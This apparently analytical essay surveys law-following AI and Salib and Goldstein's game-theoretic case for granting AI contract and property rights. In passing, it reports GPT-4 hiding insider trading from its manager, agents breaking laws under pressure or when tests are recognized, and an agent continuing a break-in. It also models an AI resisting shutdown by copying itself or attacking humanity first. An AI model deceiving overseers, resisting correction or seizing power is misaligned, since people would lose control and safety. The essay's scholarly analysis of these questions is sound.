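On the book's website, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* answers that it depends on how and how soon they do. Yudkowsky and Soares report that policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the risk "pretty high" but argued that humanity would be more likely to rally as the danger rose. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, rallying after it arrives would be too late.

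The argument is very hard to rebut once someone accepts that the system is misaligned and far stronger than everybody else, including other AIs. Its weaker premise is that training can't produce a superintelligence that cares about the law. People who work on law-following AI hope that training can.

### Henchmen and law-followers

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI set out the idea of law-following AI in a series of posts in 2022. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed it into a legal proposal about AI agents that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert can. They contrast two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever its user stands to gain more than the user risks. It might still obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A law-following AI serves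 its user only within the law and refuses illegal orders.

They expect some customers to prefer AI henchmen. A henchman wouldn't betray its boss for a lighter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. Many otherwise honest people might not mind if their agent broke minor laws for them. A company that sold only law-following agents could therefore lose business, which is a good reason to legally require agents to follow the law instead of leaving it to the market.

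Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. Language models can read statutes and court rulings directly and look up the latest versions. This could help when technology changes quickly, because a legislature that amended a law would also change what every law-following AI was supposed to do, without anyone writing new code.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognizes certain entities without legal personality.

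Intent would be a problem here, as in the break-in cases. A court could infer it from an agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. Or the legal standard could depend only on conduct, which developers can test. An agent would then comply with a ban on deceptive selling if it never made false statements to obtain someone's property.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules against injuring others. They don't demand perfect obedience to every law, and they might let an agent take some legal risk when the law is uncertain. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where AI exercises government power.

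### Where the training would happen

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field, called legal alignment, and lists several points at which a developer could build in respect for the law. The last column below is a rough estimate of how quickly a new statute could affect the model at each point.

| Where | What the developer would do | Time to reflect a new statute |
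|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Add statutes, court rulings and compliance manuals to the text | Months, until the next full training run |
| Later training | Reward lawful behavior and write legal rules into the document that describes how the model should behave | Weeks |
| System prompt, the standing instructions for a job | Name the laws that apply to the job | Hours |
| Filters | Block illegal requests and actions | Days |
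| Access to tools | Ask for the permission a person would need, for example to open medical records | Days |

System prompts and filters are the quickest methods, but also the easiest to undo. Anyone who runs a copy of the model can delete them in seconds, whereas removing a behavior the model learned in training takes some skill and computing power.

AI companies already do a little to teach their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws. By contrast, Kolt notes that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints". The next month, Amodei said that, in principle, every AI company's constitution could be required to begin with the same special section. Kolt suggests using that section for the law. A legislature could write such a requirement in a page, but it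 would then have to check whether the models obeyed the law.

### Whose law, and who interprets it?

Suppose a user in Texas asks an agent running in an Irish data center to collect information about people in Germany. The agent might follow the law of the place where it runs, where its developer or user is, or where the affected people live. Kolt and colleagues note that courts have rules for deciding which law applies, but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice for AI. The choice hardly matters for murder, theft and breaking into computers, which almost every country forbids, but it matters much more for privacy, copyright and political speech.

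Even a single rule can be unclear. In one example, an AI's instructions tell it to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to use public information to identify who runs some anonymous accounts. The AI could look at similar past cases and ask what the instruction was meant to achieve, as a judge might. But judges disagree about how much weight to give a text's purpose beyond its words. If an AI could choose whichever method suited its user, it would find a legal excuse for nearly anything. Someone else has to choose the method in advance, and the AI should stop and ask a human lawyer when a case is doubtful and the stakes are high.

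Law can also help AI with questions that would never reach a court. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, describes law as a potential coach for AI as well as an umpire. He imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the best available room costs $1,000 but an equally good one in neighboring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Courts have long had to decide what someone acting for another person may assume about that person's wishes, and an AI can learn from those decisions.

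Unjust laws pose a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues are clear that an AI should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about a tax law that harms a minority with little political power. If AIs chose which laws to follow, they could weaken the rule of law itself, so one suggestion is that they fall back on international human rights.

An AI can usually refuse to take part in a legal atrocity without breaking the law, because most laws forbid actions rather than require them. Developers could let an AI refuse tasks on moral grounds but never let it act illegally for moral reasons. This would prevent an AI from hiding refugees from a murderous government, which is a real loss, but it still seems the safer choice while nobody can reliably check an AI's moral judgment.

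Legal scholars are still working on most questions about law-following AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and are not meant to state a consensus.

### Do models obey the law under pressure?

In a 2023 experiment, researchers had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation, pressed it to earn more, and gave it a tip about a coming merger. In most runs it traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it usually hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

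More recent tests use ordinary office work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) covers 600 categories in six fields of EU law. The user makes a harmless request, nothing tempts the agent to break the law, and a program checks whether the agent's action is legal. The researchers still concluded that current training does not make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. The tests cover only single actions, so they would miss an offense spread over several steps.

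*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents build websites, design merchandise and prepare pitches for investors. The agents picked copyrighted images they had no right to use, even though each task also offered public-domain images. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, violated copyright more often under simulated time pressure and when the user expressed certain preferences.

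*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) also found that pressure mattered, using a new test called MAC-Bench. The researchers broke regulations into small rules that a program can check, then checked the full record of each agent's actions against them. They tried four kinds of pressure: authority, urgency, appeals to empathy, and obfuscation. Agents that still completed their tasks under pressure often complied with the rules much less. A customer who looked only at finished work might therefore choose an agent that breaks more rules.

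Kolt reports that explicitly telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can improve its behavior. This suggests that models are often able to obey the law but give it too little weight. The break-ins of 2026 fit that explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 noted that it was inside a real company's system and carried on.

Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. If an agent passes n independent tests without a violation, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of violations is below about

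3 ÷ n.

For 600 tests, that is 0.5%, so an agent that made a million similar decisions a day could still break the law up to 5,000 times. The calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way outside the test, but current models often recognize tests and act differently during them. A superintelligence might also break the law in ways no tester could detect.

### A legal route to a forbidden result

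An AI could defeat a law's purpose without ever breaking the law. Kolt cites a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's laws and financial data and tells it to make "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it would find tricks nobody had thought of, including some that humans couldn't understand.

The small-model loophole in California's SB 27 is a simpler example. Suppose the bill became law with a 90-day deployment lag, and a developer told its agent to speed up AI research as much as the law allowed. The agent could use the newest methods to train a model just below the bill's threshold, which would take about three days on 100,000 H100s, and start using it for research the day training finished. This would be legal but would defeat the purpose of the lag.

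A henchman would take this route, and so would an AI that had learned to obey only the letter of the law. An AI that had learned to respect the law's purpose might refuse, but it would have to guess what that purpose was. Legislators might have deliberately set the threshold to exempt smaller models. People also use exemptions routinely, and taxpayers aren't expected to ignore deductions. An AI that refused whatever seemed to go against the spirit of a law would be replacing the text legislators voted for with its own interpretation.

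Disclosure is probably the best answer. The agent could tell the developer and the regulator about the gap, and hold off if the result would be hard to reverse. Kolt and colleagues suggest using legally aligned AI to find and patch loopholes before others exploit them. But a legislature would take months to adopt a patch and the agent needs three days, so a regulator would need the power to close such a gap on its own.

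### Subject, user and maker of law

Kolt expects advanced AI agents to have three roles in the legal system. They will be subject to the law in practice, as they were in the break-ins. They will also use the law, as when a start-up's agents sign a contract to buy market data, negotiate a patent license, or sue a supplier that failed to deliver, although for now a person would have to bring the case for them. And they will help make and enforce the law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws, and some American judges have used it to research and write their opinions.

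This last role could undermine law-following AI, because an AI that always obeyed the law could still help write laws that suited it. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency and then benefits from them in its own transactions. Anthropic has already invited something similar, and credits several Claude models with helping write the constitution that guides Claude's behavior.

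Most agents will probably run on a handful of underlying models. The same model might then draft a bill, advise the company that the bill regulates and write the court's opinion on it. Courts can correct legislatures partly because different people work in each, and courts would lose some of that ability if both relied on the same model and shared its blind spots.

AI could write new rules faster than people could read them. It could also detect and punish nearly all minor offenses, most of which officials now miss. Such enforcement would make it much harder to resist an unjust law, or even to stay out of trouble long enough to challenge it in court.

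Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting AI's part in lawmaking and keeping people in charge of consequential legal decisions. This is a sensible precaution, but governments already move too slowly to keep up with AI, and limiting its role would deprive them of some of the speed they could gain from using it.

### If training works, who needs a statute?

A commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1* raised an early form of the central objection to law-following AI. If a law is obviously a good idea in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will do what the law requires anyway. The broader objection is that if developers can reliably train an AI to obey the law, they can presumably train it to do other things people want, so alignment is largely solved. If they can't, a statute ordering the AI to obey adds nothing.

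The first half leaves out whose wishes the AI follows. A developer able to train any behavior it liked could still sell AIs that break the law for their users, and an AI perfectly aligned with an extortionist would help with extortion. In the same discussion, O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. People's preferences conflict, and in a democracy the public settles some of those conflicts through law. O'Keefe and colleagues think this makes law a more legitimate target than values chosen by a company. The reply works even for a superintelligence, if its developers can control what it learns.

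The second half treats reliability as all or nothing. For the agents of 2026, cutting violations from 5% of tasks to 1% would be worthwhile, and a developer facing fines would have a reason to pay for it. A statute can also forbid a company to deploy an agent until the company has shown that the agent is law-following, which O'Keefe and colleagues want in some high-stakes settings. If no company could show this, deployment would remain illegal. Such a law would constrain the company, so it wouldn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

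A superintelligence would need much stronger proof than any current test can supply, because one serious failure might cause a disaster and a system that wanted to escape would have a strong reason to pass the test. A careful regulator would therefore have to keep refusing approval. This puts the proposal close to Yudkowsky and Soares's position, at least until researchers find a better way to know what an AI will do.

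Kolt and colleagues offer some grounds for optimism, which they admit are hopeful predictions. Law has adapted to govern multinational corporations and large bureaucracies, and capable AI could help keep other AI within the law. The comparison with corporations is weak, because a corporation acts only through people, who can refuse an order or go to prison for following it. Using AI to check AI is more promising, but it fails if the checker shares the other system's faults or cooperates with it.

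### Would a refusal stop the owner?

A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would be dangerous in a different way. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2032. A president in a tough race for reelection secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

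Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse that order, and could fear punishment for following it. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI henchmen would remove this check, and law-following agents could restore part of it. They might help even when a president is immune from prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and dissenting justices feared that this could cover an assassination ordered through the military. The order would still be illegal, so a law-following AI should refuse it.

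An owner determined to get around the refusal could retrain the model to be more obedient, if they have its weights, or switch to another model. A government can also punish a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, though that dispute concerned the company's own limits and not a legal duty.

The owner could also split the crime into tasks that each look harmless. One agent might look up the candidate's route and another might test the bus's software for flaws, without either being told about the other's task.

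A government can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI that followed the letter of German law would have had few legal grounds for refusing the regime's later orders, which is another reason to let AI refuse on moral grounds. A company can't change the law so easily, and it has to answer to courts and police as long as the state is stronger.

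*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying that agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before they receive government power. If the executive branch certified its own agents, a president planning to give illegal orders could appoint the person who signs the certificate. Courts or the legislature would therefore need their own testers, with access to the version in use. Requiring several institutions to approve any retraining would also help, because the owner would have to involve more people, any of whom could refuse or disclose the plan.

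A superintelligence could do most of the retraining work, so an owner would need few human accomplices. But if a statute banned AI henchmen, a law-following superintelligence should also refuse to build one. This would work only if the ban and the training were both in place before the owner had the system. A government that already commanded a fully obedient superintelligence would have little reason to accept one that could refuse.

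## Giving AI contract and property rights: Salib and Goldstein's proposal

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what to do if training an AI to respect the law fails and the AI ends up with goals of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose letting such an AI make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. A court could then fine the AI, and it would lose everything it expected to earn if it attacked humanity. They don't base the proposal on what an AI deserves. Corporations already have the same rights, though nobody thinks they have feelings.

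### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI that has goals people don't share, can anticipate what people will do, and is "moderately powerful", meaning it has some chance of defeating humanity but can't be sure of winning. They think even a superintelligence could be moderately powerful in this sense.

Under today's law, an AI is its developer's property, so the company may delete or retrain it at any time. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. That gives the AI a reason to resist, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Resistance gives people, including the police and the army, more reason to shut it down. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates.

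Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game between two players, humans and AI, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything, including retraining, that permanently stops the AI from pursuing its goals. An AI attack permanently disempowers or destroys humanity. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
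| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 by doing the same and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by staying peaceful and 1,000 by fighting. The AI gets more by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. That order follows from assuming that a victor takes the loser's resources, that war destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than being caught unprepared.

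Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can. A legal right against shutdown seems the obvious remedy. In the model, humans would then exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and the law would make them give it part of their 5,000 payoff. If the AI got 1,500, it would do better by obeying than by fighting, which yields 1,000. Humans would keep 3,500, more than they get by leaving the AI alone.

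But if a one-sided attack won only 3,999, the AI would still need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which together is more than there is to share. People also give something up for as long as they honor such a right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

### Trade that never ends

A contract is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might sell a vaccine formula for computing time to use for its own goals. Without courts, each party would be tempted to take what the other delivered and give nothing back. If a court can make a party pay for breaking the contract, both do better by keeping it, and each gains 3 in the model.

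No court could enforce a promise by humans and AI not to destroy each other, since the victim would not be around to sue. Peace therefore has to come from the small trades. In a single round that is hopeless, because a trade brings 3 and a surprise attack brings 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue:

3 × 1,667 = 5,001.

After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned more than an attack would have. At one trade a day, that takes a little over four and a half years.

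This sum treats a gain in 2040 as worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only of a patient player. If δ is the weight a player gives to a gain one round later, then endless trade is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ),

which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. A player with a δ of 0.999 values endless trade at 3,000 and would attack, however many rounds were on offer. With daily trades, the threshold means valuing a gain a year from now at 80% or more of the same gain today. With one trade a year, it would have to be 99.94%. Frequent trade makes peace much easier, then, and an AI could trade many times a day.

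Fear that trade will end can lead a player to attack, just as impatience can. Suppose a player is perfectly patient but thinks trade might end for good on any given day, leaving it with no further gains. Attacking becomes the better choice once the player puts that chance above 0.06% a day, or about 20% a year.

Even two patient players might fight, because attacking is still the best reply to an expected attack. How sure each must be that the other will stay peaceful depends on how much trade it expects:

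| Trades a player expects | Total gain | Confidence in the other side needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

So 1,667 trades are barely enough to keep the peace, and a small doubt would end it. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting rights would help even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because it would show the AI which choice people intend to make.

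Trade also must not have a known end. If it did, a player would gain by attacking once fewer than 1,667 trades remained. The other side would foresee this and attack a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game without a fixed last round. Their appendix does show cooperation in a three-round game, with 4 for each trade and 10 for a surprise attack, but there an attacker's total is 10 regardless of its earlier earnings. If it kept the 8 from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18, against 12 for trading. A real AI that attacked would not lose earnings it had already spent on its goals, so only the prospect of future trade can restrain it.

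As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This research is encouraging, but it concerns people and countries that could not copy themselves or double their abilities in a year. Even among countries, trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

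### When the AI pulls ahead

The proposal works only if the AI gains more from trade than from conquest. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so a peaceful, even split would leave both better off. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, it could expect about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) from fighting and would refuse any split that left humans more than about a tenth. A bargain would still be possible, but on terrible terms for people. If the AI were certain to win and war would destroy nothing, no bargain would be possible.

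Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could be fined or lose its permission to trade if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or invested in political influence. It might have to log how it used its compute and give regulators copies of its weights. The fine would depend on how far the offense helped the AI toward uncontrollable power, since there might be no immediate damage. The AI would have no right to reproduce, improve itself or keep its affairs private.

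They also want to make attacking people less worthwhile for an AI. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, since that would hurt an AI far more than people. All of this seems sensible while regulators can still inspect an AI, but one that could hide its research from them could evade the duties and perhaps disable the switch.

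Courts must also be able to bind both sides. Binding people is fairly easy, since a judge can order a company to pay an AI once a statute allows it. A legislature could still tax away whatever the AI earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom do this to foreign companies or immigrants, who can't vote either, because it would end a trade that benefits everyone. To bind the AI, a court must find and seize its assets, which it can do only while banks and data centers obey the court and the AI can't prevent the seizure.

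### What could people still sell?

The third condition is that humans have something the AI wants to buy. They could sell resources at first, but only until the AI owned the ones it valued more than people did. After that, humans would have to sell their labor. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might pay for human labor even if the AI could do every job better.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

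The proposal works only if people don't use up what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, since they can live without chips. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply for itself. The average American's way of life uses roughly nine kilowatts, enough to run about a dozen H100s. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but nothing obliges the AI to leave people alive while it builds them.

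Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Betty can't charge more than the $500 Alice would lose in fees by doing the job herself. If Alice learned to finish the return in one minute, that limit would drop to about $17, and Alice's fees would have to rise to $30,000 an hour to bring it back to $500. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with people to become more valuable as AI becomes more capable. That happens only if the AI improves faster at the work it prefers to do than at the work it might hire people to do.

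Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference for AI so strong that it risks nothing by attacking and gains nothing from trade: "We are dead either way." Rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to reach that level and then attacked when people could no longer win. They consider this risk worth taking because, in their model, war would otherwise come almost at once. But that result depends on their choice to model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that each side might instead prefer peace as long as the other kept it, which would make the risk harder to justify.

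### Who answers for the harm?

To own property and make contracts in its own name, an AI would need at least some legal personality, the status of having its own rights and duties. States have given this status to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so they could give it to AI. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues that states should not give AI this status for now.

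Chesterman thinks that making autonomous systems legal persons would make it harder to settle who pays when they do damage, although the practical argument for doing so is that it would make this easier. A corporation is a group of people, and a court can trace its decisions to them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Software can already make contracts for its users without being a legal person. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm.

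On the moral case, Chesterman finds no evidence that any AI is conscious, and warns against treating an AI's eloquence as evidence of experience. American courts have refused personhood even to chimpanzees because they can't bear legal duties, although critics point out that infants can't either. Chesterman would reconsider if an AI showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

The moral objection has little force against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because their model needs only an AI that responds to incentives. The proposal also partly answers the practical objection, since the AI would own property and could pay damages. A manufacturer might still shift the blame to an AI with almost no money, so the law would have to require minimum assets or insurance. One of Chesterman's own options is to let AI act for people but never in its own name. That might be enough for ordinary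 commerce, but the AI would have no property to lose.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) also objected in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an October 30 speech to a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that granting them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone they harmed to deal with a faceless entity.

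He is surely right about the AI of 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, lawyers knew which company to sue, and personhood would have let OpenAI blame the AI. A legislature could grant AI rights and still keep developers liable. California, for example, does not let developers plead that an AI acted autonomously. But the rights Salib and Goldstein propose would stop a developer from destroying an AI at will, and a court might hesitate to make a company pay for harm done by a system it was no longer allowed to switch off. The objection is weaker for an AI that has already escaped everyone's control, because suing its developer might compensate the victims but would not restrain the AI.

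### Would the rights have to come first?

Salib and Goldstein want these rights in force by the time the first moderately powerful AI appears, and preferably much earlier. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so letting it keep a share shows that they mean to cooperate. The same offer to an AI that already threatens them would look like an attempt to buy time. Judges also won't enforce an AI's contracts until a statute requires it, and passing one takes time. The rights would be credible only if they existed before superintelligence, early enough for AI systems to see courts enforce them against people.

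Contract and property rights could also come too early to be useful. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. The law lets children cancel most contracts because they make bad bargains. Salib and Goldstein would similarly wait to give AI these rights until it can reliably use them to its own benefit. Chesterman goes further and warns that creating AI persons in advance would "reframe law as prophecy", possibly a self-fulfilling one.

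Passing the law early may still not make it credible. Salib and Goldstein tell readers who fear an irreversible mistake that if some AI did something terrifying, people would unite against sharing the world with AI, and the rights would probably not stop them. But then an AI that had done nothing wrong could lose its rights because of what another AI did. If it put the chance of that at more than about 20% a year, it would gain more by attacking first than by trading every day. A legislature could lower the risk by requiring a court to find a particular AI guilty before anyone could take its property, but this would also slow people down if they needed to act against all AIs.
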